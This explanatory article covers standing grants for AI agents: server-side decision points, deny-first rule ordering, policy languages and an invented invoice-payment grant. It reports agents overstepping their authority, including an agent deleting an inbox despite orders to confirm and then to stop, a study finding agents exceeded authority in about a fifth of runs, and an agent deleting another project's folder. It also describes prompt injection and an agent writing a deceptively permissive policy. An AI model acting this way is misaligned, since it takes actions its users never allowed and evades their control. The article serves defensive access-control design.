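# Standing grants for AI agents: approving actions in advance, checking them on the server, and keeping a reviewable record

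## What is a standing grant?

A standing grant is a permission that a person writes in advance so that an AI agent can later take certain actions without asking again. An agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that does tasks on someone's behalf, such as answering mail, editing files or paying bills. It acts through tool calls, each of which names an operation, such as "make payment", and supplies its arguments, such as the payee and the amount. Many products connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent look up which operations a service offers and then call them. An agent can discover new tools in the middle of a task (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), so its user cannot read a complete list of possible actions beforehand.

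The simplest safeguard is an approval prompt, where the program stops before a call runs and shows it to a person. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, includes an example in which the agent is about to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`. The user can answer yes, answer no, switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin the same way. A plain yes approves only that call. "Don't ask again" creates a standing grant by saving a rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt, including in later sessions. SEAgent, the research system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), has a similar button, "Always allow this pattern", which adds a new rule to the policy database. So a person may create a grant deliberately on a settings page, or with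 one keypress while thinking about something else.

### Allow, deny or ask

A system with standing grants must be able to allow a proposed tool call, deny it, or ask a human. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, defines the decision as a function of four inputs: the tool, the arguments of the call, the current state of the system, and the policy, meaning all the grants and rules in force. The state matters because the right decision for the same call can change over time. For example, a €140 payment may be fine on the third of the month but exceed the monthly budget on the twenty-eighth because of earlier spending.

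Agentao calls the third answer "prompt", Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, calls it REQUIRE_APPROVAL, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "review". *Data Governance* treats this answer as what distinguishes control over actions from ordinary access control. Access control decides whether someone may reach a resource, so a yes or no is enough. An agent that is allowed to read a firm's accounts may still need to stop for approval before it moves the firm's money.

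Two components apply the policy. The decision point is the service that compares the proposed call with the policy and returns one of the three answers. The enforcement point holds the call until that answer arrives, then acts on it. In the system that Shaw tested, the enforcement point is a client library that wraps each tool function and sends every call to the decision point first. In other designs, it is a proxy between the agent and the tool server. The older model, which the US standards agency NIST set out in SP 800-207, places the enforcement point between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* moves it to the tool call.

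A policy has no effect on a call that doesn't pass through an enforcement point. Anthropic gives the example of a user who restricts Claude Code's web-fetching tool to a single domain. If the agent may also run shell commands, it can still reach any address with a program such as `curl`.

### Approvals, tokens and typed instructions

A one-off approval covers a single call and then expires. *Permission grants*, part of x1agent's product documentation, describes how a server can guarantee this. A `once` grant has a field for the time it was used, which starts empty. A single database operation checks that the field is empty and fills it in, so if two calls try to use the same grant at once, exactly one succeeds. x1agent also offers a `session` scope, which ends with the conversation, and a `persistent` scope, or "standing approval", which lasts until someone revokes it. Its developers recommend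 `once` for discrete, sensitive actions such as sending an e-mail to a particular person.

An access token is a piece of data that a server issues after a login and that a program presents with each later request. According to the blogger embesozzi, who works on authorisation for agents, the user usually logs in once, and the agent receives the session token and then acts freely within the token's scope. A standing grant is stored in the policy, where the decision point looks it up, so the agent has nothing to carry. The term can be confusing because some technical documents use "grant" for the permission behind a token. *DAAP* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone may submit for discussion as an internet standard), requires an agent to obtain "an explicit grant" from its user and has an authorisation server issue a "Grant Token".

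The third neighbour, a typed instruction, is the one people are most likely to mistake for a standing grant. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting". It began deleting the messages in Yue's inbox anyway (Fortune, 2026). Yue ordered it to stop from a phone, but it kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue's instruction was input to a language model, which may weigh it against other input, misread it or lose track of it. Nothing outside the model blocked the deletions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of such incidents, calls this kind of failure "unfollowed constraints". Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions shape what the model tries to do and the program around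 the model enforces the permission rules.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents overstep when only their instructions restrain them. In each of its 286 tasks, the agent could finish the job properly but was deliberately left able to do something its user had not authorised. The study ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, and agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and framework, but was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when given malicious instructions (17.6%).

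Zhang and colleagues show that current models exceed typed limits often enough that those limits need a firmer safeguard. But they derived every task from 44 documented cases of overstepping and built a source of pressure into each, so their results don't justify their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what was authorised.

### Grant G-17

Take an invented design firm whose owner lets an AI assistant handle incoming invoices. The owner writes one standing grant, number G-17.

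| Term | Value in G-17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | the firm's invoice assistant |
| Action | pay an invoice |
| Payees | Lindqvist Paper, Marlow Hosting, Tern Couriers |
| Limit per payment | €200 |
| Limit per calendar month | €1,000 for the three suppliers together |
| Last day | 31 March 2027 |

The owner is the grantor, the person whose authority the grant carries. The system requests the owner's approval for every payment that G-17 does not cover. The firm also has a deny rule, D-3, which blocks any payment to a bank account other than the one on file for that supplier.

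On 4 February 2027 the assistant proposes to pay Marlow Hosting €140. The payee is on the list, the amount is under €200, and the date is before the end of March. The firm has paid €310 under the grant so far that month, so the new total would be €450. The decision point returns "allow" and the payment goes out without anyone seeing a prompt. This is an automatic approval, because the owner decided weeks earlier to allow a class of payments that includes this one.

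Five days later an invoice for €260 arrives from Tern Couriers. The amount exceeds the limit per payment, so G-17 does not apply and the system asks the owner. A grant only adds permission, so the owner can still approve a payment outside its limits. The owner reviews the invoice and approves it. The approval covers only this invoice and does not change G-17, so the system would ask again if another bill for €260 arrived the following week.

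The third invoice, on 11 February, is from Lindqvist Paper for €95. It satisfies every term of G-17, but it has a new account number, which is a common sign of invoice fraud. D-3 therefore matches, and the decision point returns a denial. A deny rule overrides any grant, as in Claude Code, where a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The owner again gets no prompt, because a hurried person can click yes on one. If the supplier has changed banks, the owner has to confirm the new number and update the file.

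### Why not simply ask every time?

The argument for standing grants is that human attention is limited. If the assistant asked about every small invoice, the owner would get many near-identical questions, nearly all with the same right answer, and would probably stop reading them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamp approvals, and advises firms to keep human review for decisions that a human might actually change. In Yan's experiment, a few standing rules cut the number of prompts in a simulated day from 18 to about 11, though it is harder to tell whether such rules leave people better protected.

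User complaints are a poor measure of the harm done by too many prompts. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts reports of failed delegation by type. Only 81 reports (1.2%) involve agents that asked when they should have gone ahead, compared with 276 for agents that took a serious step without asking and 498 for agents that widened the task on their own. But people who would report a deleted folder seldom report a needless question. Too many questions also lead to careless answers, which people are unlikely to notice in themselves.

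AWS describes a persistent trust grant as one in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later operations that match it go ahead without re-approval. It acknowledges that such grants shift human judgment "from moment-to-moment to at-grant time". The reviewer therefore has less information when deciding. For example, the owner who writes G-17 in the winter has not seen the March invoices. AWS therefore wants firms to tie each grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and to make it auditable and revocable. It rejects wildcard grants, which approve every future operation of some type whatever the arguments. A grant to "pay invoices" that specified no payees or amounts would be a wildcard grant.

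G-17 easily passes that test, but it meets another part of the guidance less clearly. AWS lists financial transactions among the higher-risk operations, which it says should either be ineligible for persistent grants or require fresh confirmation at fixed intervals. Small payments to known suppliers are far from the riskiest transactions, but on a strict reading G-17 is acceptable only because it ends on 31 March, when the owner must review it or let it lapse.

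### Zero standing privilege

One school of thought in computer security objects to standing grants altogether. Its principle, zero standing privilege, is that no account should hold authority when it has no task that needs it. The security company SSH, in *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP)*, credits the term to the analyst firm Gartner. The principle is stricter than least privilege, which gives each account the smallest set of permissions it can work with. *Zero Standing Privileges*, from the authorisation vendor Permit.io, describes the difference as one between what an identity can do and when it can do it. An automation agent that can only open support tickets satisfies least privilege, but it violates zero standing privilege if it keeps that permission between tickets.

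G-17 does too, since it is still in force on a Sunday night when no invoice is due. CrowdStrike, another security vendor, adds that an approval that grants indefinite access only defers the problem, and it explicitly applies the principle to AI agents.

The objection is stronger for agents, for two reasons. First, they do not know at the outset which tools a task will require, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), so whoever grants them permissions in advance tends to grant too many. Second, they are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or an e-mail and the model follows it as if it came from the user. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that a broad grant helps the agent finish its task but leaves authority the task did not need available to an injected instruction. As a remedy, embesozzi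 proposes approving each sensitive action when the agent attempts it. The workflow pauses, and the user signs that one action with a passkey, a cryptographic key that never leaves the user's device.

Much of this argument is about credentials. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* objects to credentials that stay valid across sessions and systems, because a thief who obtains one can use all the access it carries for as long as it lasts. A thief who copied the text of G-17 would learn the names of three suppliers but couldn't use it to make a payment. Each payment still has to go through the decision point, which compares the payee, amount, running total and date with the grant as it stands at that moment. If the owner has withdrawn G-17, the next payment brings a prompt.

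Zero standing privilege also depends on rules written beforehand. Saviynt's *What is Zero Standing Privilege (ZSP)?* describes deciding each access request by predetermined policies or by criteria drawn from behavioural analytics. The rule remains in place between uses, but the access does not. One system can therefore use both standing grants and zero standing privilege. The assistant holds no payment credential, and when the decision point allows a payment under G-17, the server issues a credential valid only for that payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a similar design, in which the server issues authority only after evaluating the particular call.

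This reply holds only if the check runs on every payment. If the assistant also has the password to the firm's bank account, it can bypass the check, so G-17 does not limit its payments and the critics are right about the password.

G-17 limits the damage from injection but does not prevent it. A forged invoice for €195 in the name of Marlow Hosting, with the correct account number, would pass every check, because the decision point only compares terms and cannot check whether the firm owes the money. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asks for checks that "validate intent at the moment of action", but G-17 has no such check. In the first quarter of 2027, a fully compromised assistant could pay out at most €3,000 under the grant, and only to the accounts on file for three known suppliers. With a passkey prompt for each invoice, the owner would catch the forgery if they read the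 invoice carefully, but that brings back the problem of attention.

For that reason, it seems sensible to decide whether a standing grant can cover an action by the action's stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks of low criticality and high reversibility. For sensitive systems, it would limit access to the duration of the task and require human approval where appropriate. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), likewise recommends human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", and Okta endorses zero standing privilege "where feasible". G-17 meets the paper's criticality condition better than its reversibility condition, because the sums are small but a bank transfer is hard to get back.

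## How is a grant written so that a machine can tell what it covers?

A bookkeeper could apply the table for G-17 without trouble, but a decision point would have to guess at some of its terms. The table doesn't settle whether a payment of exactly €200 fits, whether "Marlow Hosting Ltd" is the same payee as Marlow Hosting, or in which time zone 31 March ends. A usable grant has eight parts: the grantor, the agent, the action, the target, bounds on the other arguments, a cumulative limit on many actions together, a time window and an expiry date. A program must be able to check each of them without interpreting anything. In a structured form, G-17 might look like this:

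```json
{
  "id": "G-17",
  "grantor": "owner@studio.example",
  "agent": "invoice-assistant",
  "action": "pay_invoice",
  "target": { "supplier_id": ["S-014", "S-022", "S-031"] },
  "arguments": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": { "more_than": 0, "at_most": 200.00 }
  },
  "cumulative": { "at_most": 1000.00, "per": "calendar_month",
                  "across": "all_targets" },
  "window": { "days": "any", "hours": "any" },
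  "expires": "2027-04-01T00:00:00+02:00"
}
```

The grant identifies suppliers by their numbers in the firm's records instead of by name. "At most" includes €200 itself, and the lower bound excludes negative amounts, which would otherwise pass any upper limit. The grant expires at the first moment of 1 April in Berlin. The owner hasn't restricted when payments can be made before then, though a more cautious owner might allow them only on weekdays. The decision point gets everything it needs from the call and the clock except the total paid so far this month, which has to come from the server's own records.

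Writing all this out takes effort, and designers have tried many ways to reduce it for users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The proposed systems let users express permissions in forms ranging from free text and fixed choices such as "Always" or "Once" to structured rules and, in one system, arbitrary program code. Twelve of the 21 try to reduce the user's effort. Of those twelve, five also enforce the resulting permissions deterministically and two specify them formally, but none does both.

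Any form of grant can match too much or too little. A grant that matches too little usually causes an unnecessary prompt, but one that matches too much allows actions the grantor never meant to approve. The effects are reversed for a deny rule, which fails to block some actions when it matches too little. The table shows how the payment terms of G-17 might look in five forms.

| Form | G-17 in that form | Could match too much | Could match too little |
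| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope or URL pattern | `payments.write`, or any request to `/payments` | any payee, any amount | the same payment after the bank moves it to `/v2/payments` |
| Conditions on arguments | supplier on the list and amount at most 200 | £200, if the author forgot the currency | €140 that the tool reports as 14,000 cents |
| Consequence category | "spend money: allow" | payroll, advertising, travel | a payment tool labelled "edits records" |
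| Mission | "pay our usual suppliers' small invoices" | whatever the interpreter considers small | a regular supplier the interpreter doesn't consider usual |
| Proved property | "this program pays only these three, at most €200 each" | the same program, run every day | a harmless program that the prover cannot handle |

### Scopes and URL patterns

OAuth 2.0, the standard that services use to give programs limited access to a user's account, expresses permissions as scopes, which are short strings such as `read` or `purchase.create`. A scope normally doesn't restrict a call's arguments. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* that scopes suit agents badly, because a broad scope gives an agent more power than the task needs and a narrow one causes repeated failures that interrupt the task. A companion Internet-Draft, *AI Agent Authorization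 Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), keeps scopes only as an optional outer limit and sets finer conditions within it.

URL patterns are somewhat finer. The company human.tech makes a proxy that holds a user's credentials and forwards an agent's web requests, and the company's *Policies & Approval* explains how to approve some of those requests by address. A pattern matches the start of the address's path, `*` stands for exactly one segment, and the proxy ignores query strings. The pattern `api.github.com/repos/*/*/git/refs` lets an agent create branches in any GitHub repository. But it also lets the agent delete a branch or overwrite its history, because those requests use longer addresses that start the same way, and a match on the address overrides the rules about request methods. The documented remedy is a second, narrower pattern ending in `/heads`, which always requires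 approval and takes precedence. This works well if whoever writes the first pattern knows GitHub's addresses well enough to see that the second is necessary.

### Conditions on arguments

A policy language can test the arguments themselves. Two common ones are Cedar, which AWS developed, and Rego, the language of a policy engine called Open Policy Agent. In Rego, G-17 becomes a rule whose conditions must all hold:

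```rego
package invoices

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.agent == "invoice-assistant"
    input.action == "pay_invoice"
    input.supplier_id in {"S-014", "S-022", "S-031"}
    input.currency == "EUR"
    input.amount > 0
    input.amount <= 200
    input.paid_this_month + input.amount <= 1000
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns("2027-04-01T00:00:00+02:00")
}
```

Each line narrows the rule, so an author who forgets one widens the grant, and nothing in the remaining text looks wrong. For example, a sample rule in the published Rego draft permits orders "during business hours" by testing that the hour is at least 9 and less than 18. It doesn't test the day of the week, so it also permits an order at noon on Sunday. The function it calls returns the hour in Coordinated Universal Time unless the author adds a time zone, so in winter the rule would permit orders in Berlin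 from 10:00 to 19:00 local time.

Liu and colleagues want agents to carry such rules between organisations. The agent writes a Rego policy and places it in `authorization_details`, a field for structured requests that Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023) specified in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*. The agent also supplies a plain list of actions and locations. An authorisation server checks the policy's syntax, rejects dangerous functions such as outgoing web calls, and compares the list with what the agent is allowed to do. It also decides whether the user must consent, then issues a token that contains the policy or a reference to it. The server that holds the resource, such as a shop's server, evaluates every action against the policy. If the policy does not allow an action, this server refuses it and can return a description of the authority required, which the agent can use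 to request a wider policy.

The agent drafts its own limits, which is a weak point. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could write a policy that looks strict but contains a hidden permissive path, and they recommend only light automatic analysis to catch obvious cases. They also recommend, but do not require, that policies deny by default, so a policy that starts from `default allow = true` and lists a few exceptions could pass the syntax check. Replacing a policy is even harder to supervise, because it is undecidable whether one Rego policy permits only a subset of what another permits, meaning that no program can answer the question for every pair. A server that receives a supposedly narrower policy may therefore have to rely on the plain list of actions and locations.

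A person who consents to such a policy will probably read a summary of it, and the two can differ. In *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), a user asks an agent to "add something cheap to cart" on the night of 11 November. The agent turns "cheap" into a limit of $50, and the consent screen offers to add items "under $50" during that day's promotion. The sample rule, a one-line illustration, is `input.transaction.amount <= 50.0`, which includes exactly $50. More seriously, it has no condition about the cart, so on its own it would also cover a purchase.

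*AC4A* (2026), a research system for controlling agents' access, lets a user type a request, such as access to the calendar for July, and generates a formal permission from it. The user can review or change that permission before it takes effect. This is the right thing for the user to review, because it is the rule the system will enforce. However, permissions can overlap, and removing one does not end access that another also covers. The user has to manage these overlaps.

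### Consequence categories

Few people will ever read Rego, so Yan proposes letting them write rules about four kinds of consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. Yan uses a language model to decide which tools belong to which category. The model reads a tool's name, description and accepted arguments, then labels the kind of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects anyone besides the user. The same paper includes a user study of how this approach affects people's decisions.

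To test the model, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled all 120, with high agreement. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, then ran it on the other 100 without changing the instructions further. The model's action labels exactly matched the human labels for 69.0% of these unseen tools, and its main action label was right for 90.0%. Many of the errors were therefore in secondary capabilities, which can matter just as much to a rule. Across all 120 tools, the model's labels matched exactly for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching and 16.7% for a method that sorted tools into read, write and admin scopes, as OAuth services often do.

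Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category, and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. Yan's proxy also asks the user whenever the model's confidence score is below 0.6. This reduced the share of forbidden tools missed only to 11%, and raised the share of other tools wrongly stopped to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools scored below the threshold, and most of the model's mistakes scored above it. In a separate test of ten difficult tools, five received different action labels when the model classified them repeatedly, and some of those five still scored above 0.6. A higher threshold would presumably catch more errors but also prompt the user more often.

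The test set was harder than an ordinary collection of tools, so 14% is not an estimate for everyday use. But Yan did not test any descriptions written to mislead. The model also classified each tool without using the arguments of individual calls, so it could not distinguish a harmless database query from a destructive one sent through the same tool. Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

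### Missions

Some tasks are hard to reduce to categories or conditions. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), an Internet-Draft, handles these with a "mission", a description in ordinary language of what the agent intends to do. The agent sends the proposed mission to a "person server", which the user has chosen to represent them, and may attach a list of tools. The user can question the agent, and the user or the server can edit the description and the list before approving the mission.

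The approved mission is a small file that contains the approver, the agent, the time of approval, the mission text and, optionally, the approved tools. The person server computes a SHA-256 hash of the file, which changes if any character in the file changes. The agent sends this hash and the approver's address with its requests to other services, which never receive the mission text. Neither side can reword the mission undetected afterwards, because the new text would have a different hash.

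The agent can use the tools on the approved list without asking permission for each call. In Hardt's example, the task is to plan a trip to Japan for two adults with a budget of "around $5k", and the agent must propose an itinerary before booking anything. It requests tools for searching the web, booking flights and booking hotels. The approved list contains web search and a tool for reading files and pages, so the agent would have to make another request before booking a flight. The person server would check that request against the mission text and a log of all the agent's requests and reports so far.

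This makes missions flexible but their coverage uncertain. The hash proves which text the user approved, but a person or a model must still judge each time whether an action fits it, such as whether a hotel that brings the total to $5,300 is within "around $5k". The approved list is precise, but it identifies tools only by name and description and cannot limit their arguments. If the user had put the hotel tool on the list, the budget would not have limited individual calls to that tool. The mission file also has no field for an expiry date. A mission normally ends when the user accepts the agent's report that the work is complete, which suits a holiday better than a firm's ongoing invoices.

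### Proved properties

With the forms described so far, a server checks one call at a time. If the agent instead writes a program and submits it for approval, a server can examine everything the program might do before any of it runs. The software project clauz3 does this with a theorem prover, a tool that checks whether a statement follows logically from others. Its *Approval policies* describes a policy file with two kinds of rule. One approves a program automatically when the prover can prove every property on a `when_proven` list. The other rejects a program unless the prover can prove every property on an `unless_proven` list, and a rejection overrides any approval.

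The service checks whether a program entails a property by adding the property to the program as an extra guarantee and trying to prove the whole again. The program doesn't have to mention the property. For example, a program that sends no e-mail satisfies "sends at most ten e-mails", although a search of its text would find no such promise. This is particularly useful for block lists. Searching the code for `ceo@example.com` would miss a program that takes its recipients from a spreadsheet, but clauz3 rejects that program unless the prover can show that the address never receives a message.

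A proof covers only the properties that the policy lists. If a policy approves any program that writes only to Bob and Ann, it also approves one that sends Bob ten thousand e-mails. The example policy therefore requires two more properties, that no recipient appears twice and that the program sends at most ten messages. If the prover can't establish all three, the request goes to a human. G-17 needs its monthly limit for the same reason, since a list of three trusted suppliers doesn't prevent the same €195 payment from going out every hour.

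clauz3 can't yet express that monthly limit. It proves properties of one program and keeps no running total across requests, so an agent could submit the same approved program every morning. There is a smaller gap in its treatment of errors. When the service cannot evaluate a rule, for example because the rule refers to a property that doesn't exist, it skips the rule. clauz3 presents this as a safe fallback, because a program that matches no rule goes to a human. On that description, however, a misspelled rejection rule would drop out and an approval rule could still apply.

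### From one approval to a general rule

Most people will instead create grants by ticking "always allow this" on a prompt, and the software must then determine what "this" covers. An approval to search one folder could extend to one file, that folder, the whole disk or every future use of the search tool, because the approved call is consistent with all of these.

Many products grant permission by tool, but *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) calls a tool's identity "a poor proxy for security risk". The paper presents Conleash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Conleash describes each call by where its data comes from, where the data goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. It orders these descriptions from narrow to broad, so after a call that touches `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the user can extend the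 approval to everything in `lib` or everything in `src`. A later call goes ahead only if an earlier approval covers it in all four respects. Because each respect has only a few classes, Conleash can always decide whether one permission contains another, which is impossible for Rego policies in general.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls, and found 291 calls that crossed a boundary the user had approved earlier. In one, an agent working in one project's folder deleted another project's folder. "Always Allow" for a whole tool caught none of the 291, and Conleash caught 278, or 95.5%. The comparison favors Conleash, because the researchers labelled the crossings by Conleash's own definition of a boundary, and a permission for a whole tool cannot detect a change of argument. The more informative result is that, by that definition, about one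 call in five went beyond what the user had agreed to.

Conleash still needs a language model to translate each call into its four labels, so it shares some of the weakness of Yan's mapper. Its rules also cannot express "allow for today" or an amount of money, so it could not represent G-17.

Software that generalises automatically has a more basic problem. Li and colleagues describe an ideal in which the program looks for the smallest set of rules that agrees with all the user's past decisions. But a rule that covers the whole disk is no longer than a rule that covers one folder. If the user has never refused anything, both rules fit the record equally well, and nothing in the record limits how broad the rule can be. In practice, Conleash avoids this by offering a few candidate rules and letting the user choose.

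Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, built a platform for testing such designs and used simulated users to compare six permission assistants. No design was best in every context. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan's summary of the result, a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a model instead predicts what the user would decide from their earlier choices, without writing a rule. This can spare people many decisions, but the grantor has no text to read, correct or withdraw.

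human.tech takes the most cautious route. An administrator who approves a request can also let identical requests through for a limited time, from 15 minutes to 4 hours in the dashboard. The system derives the scope from the request on the screen, and its documentation claims that such a grant can only cover what the approver has just seen. That is not quite true, because "identical" means the same credential, request method and address. The content of the request is not part of the definition, so if a payment service takes the amount there, an approval for €140 would also cover €14,000.

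### Tying the grant to the tool's content

Any grant that names a tool depends on that name keeping the same meaning, which MCP does not guarantee. Tools can come from independent developers, and no central authority checks that their names or descriptions are accurate. Two servers can each offer a tool called `pay_invoice`. A supplier can also update a tool to add an optional argument, such as `pay_to_account`, that overrides the account on file. G-17 has no condition on that argument, because the argument didn't exist when the owner wrote the grant.

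AAuth fixes the text of a mission with a hash, and the Rego draft can do the same for a policy. G-17 could do it for the tool, by replacing the bare action name with an entry such as this:

```json
"tool": {
  "server": "payments.studio.example",
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "sha256": "9f2c..."
}
```

The hash would cover the tool's name, description and list of arguments at the time the owner approved the grant. If any of these changed, the grant would no longer match and the next payment would trigger a prompt. The decision point should also refuse to apply the grant to a call with an argument that the grant doesn't mention, which would catch `pay_to_account` even without a hash.

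A matching hash proves only that the tool's name, description and arguments are unchanged. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the operator can change its code without changing the hash. A firm that runs the tool itself can include the code in the hash.

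## How does the server decide before a person is asked?

A standing grant can replace a human answer at two moments. One is when an agent asks for access and the user would normally see a consent screen. The other is when the agent, which may already have access, attempts a particular action.

SailPoint's *JIT Automation Policies*, the manual for an identity-management product, describes how the product automates decisions on requests for temporary access to cloud accounts. When an agent or an employee requests access, the product looks for a policy that declines the request, then for one that approves it. If neither exists, the request waits for an administrator. One sample policy gives a data team read-only access to stored files for up to seven days. After the product issues the credential, its policies do not affect which files the agent opens.

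The server could not enforce G-17 by checking only when the invoice assistant first asks for access. At that point, it can tell that the assistant wants to make payments, and perhaps that none will exceed €200, but it can't check the payee or the account because no invoice has arrived. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for a decision on each action instead of broad trust at the start. The standards work doesn't always include that check. *OAuth Mission* (2026), an Internet-Draft on issuing access for an approved task, treats enforcement of each action as "a separate, optional layer".

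### The decision procedure

At the second moment, the decision point can follow a short procedure:

```text
decide(request):
    agent = authenticate(request.credential)
    if agent is unknown:
        return DENY, "unknown agent"

    call = normalise(request)
    if normalisation fails:
        return DENY, "unreadable request"

    state = clock and running totals, from the server's records

    for each deny rule about this kind of action:
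        if the rule matches, or a field it needs is missing:
            return DENY, rule.id

    for each grant in force:
        if every term holds for agent, call and state:
            return ALLOW, grant.id

    return ASK, "no grant covers this call"
```

If any step crashes or times out, the answer is DENY.

The server authenticates the sender first, because any program can put the invoice assistant's name in a request. It applies the invoice assistant's grant only after a credential confirms that the assistant sent the request. The credential identifies the program but not the reason for the call, so an assistant following a forged e-mail still authenticates correctly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore proposes also sending the policy engine the origin of the instruction, so that it can distinguish a user's request from text the agent found in a document.

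Normalisation puts each value into one standard form. The payment tool may report €140 as 14,000 cents, and a supplier may print its account number with spaces that the firm's records leave out. Without normalisation, G-17 would treat the payment as too large and D-3 would treat the account as new. Those errors only block or delay legitimate payments, but others can let a forbidden action through. For example, a rule that blocks one web host may miss the same name in capitals or with a full stop at the end. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system in which the network proxy sends the decision point only lower-case host names with no port number or final full stop.

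The table shows how the procedure handles the three February invoices. The enforcement point in front of the payment service adds the account number from each invoice, because D-3 needs it.

| Step | Marlow Hosting, 4 February | Tern Couriers, 9 February | Lindqvist Paper, 11 February |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticate | invoice assistant | invoice assistant | invoice assistant |
| Normalise | S-022, 140.00 EUR | S-031, 260.00 EUR | S-014, 95.00 EUR |
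| Deny rules | account matches the file | account matches the file | account differs: DENY, D-3 |
| Grants | every term of G-17 holds: ALLOW, G-17 | over 200.00, so G-17 does not apply | not reached |
| Otherwise | not reached | ASK | not reached |

### Why deny rules come first

If the procedure checked grants before deny rules, it would return ALLOW for the Lindqvist payment before reaching D-3, and €95 would go to an account that may belong to a fraudster.

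*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, lists several real forms of this mistake. An old "always allow" can override a newer deny rule. A hook, a small program that runs before each tool call, can also override a deny rule by returning "allow". The catalogue recommends applying deny rules before anything else, including hooks and approval requests, but notes that its own software does not yet do this.

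Policy engines can get the same result without relying on order. *Tether* (2026), which describes a formally verified policy engine, collects the answers of all the matching rules and then combines them:

- If any matching rule denies the action, the decision is deny.
- If at least one rule matches and all of them allow it, the decision is allow.
- If no rule matches, a default applies.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the same scheme and points out that the default determines whether the policy is a list of forbidden actions (default allow) or permitted ones (default deny). For standing grants, the natural default is to ask a person.

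*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) ranks three outcomes from highest to lowest priority: deny, human approval, and allow. A rule that requires human approval therefore overrides a grant. The owner could add "ask about every payment in the last week of March" without changing G-17. The procedure above would need one more loop to check such rules, after the deny rules and before the grants.

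The drawback of applying denials first is that no grant can make an exception to a deny rule. SailPoint's manual includes an example in which senior engineers get automatic approval for permissions that everyone else must not have. The example gives the approval policy a higher priority number, but the product compares priorities only among policies of the same type and always applies declines first. The example works because the decline policy lists "all other employees". If an administrator left out that list, the policy would apply to everyone and the senior engineers would lose their access. Exceptions have to go into the deny rule itself, which is awkward but lets anyone who reads the rule see what it blocks.

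### The order in DAAP

DAAP, the Internet-Draft that uses "grant" for the permission behind a token, automates the first of the two moments. Kumar (2026), in *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)*, lets developers write rules that approve or deny an agent's request for access before the user sees a consent screen. Section 14.4 fixes the order:

1. If the developer has connected an external policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar, the server consults it first, and any decision it returns is final.
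2. The server applies the built-in `auto_deny` rules.
3. The server applies the built-in `auto_approve` rules.
4. If no rule matches, the user sees the consent screen.

Kumar concludes that restrictive policies "cannot be bypassed by a conflicting allow rule". This holds at most between the two kinds of built-in rule. Suppose a firm has a built-in rule against deleting e-mail and an external engine whose general policy allows whatever the mail assistant requests. The engine returns "allow", which is final, so the server never checks the deny rule.

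Under the draft, an external engine can answer only allow or deny, so it can't refer a request to the built-in rules or the consent screen. Read literally, the draft gives neither of them any effect while the engine is working. If the engine doesn't answer in time (Kumar recommends a limit of five seconds), the server denies the request by default, but the developer can choose to have it fall back on the built-in rules instead. With that setting, the firm's rule against deleting e-mail would work only while the external engine was down.

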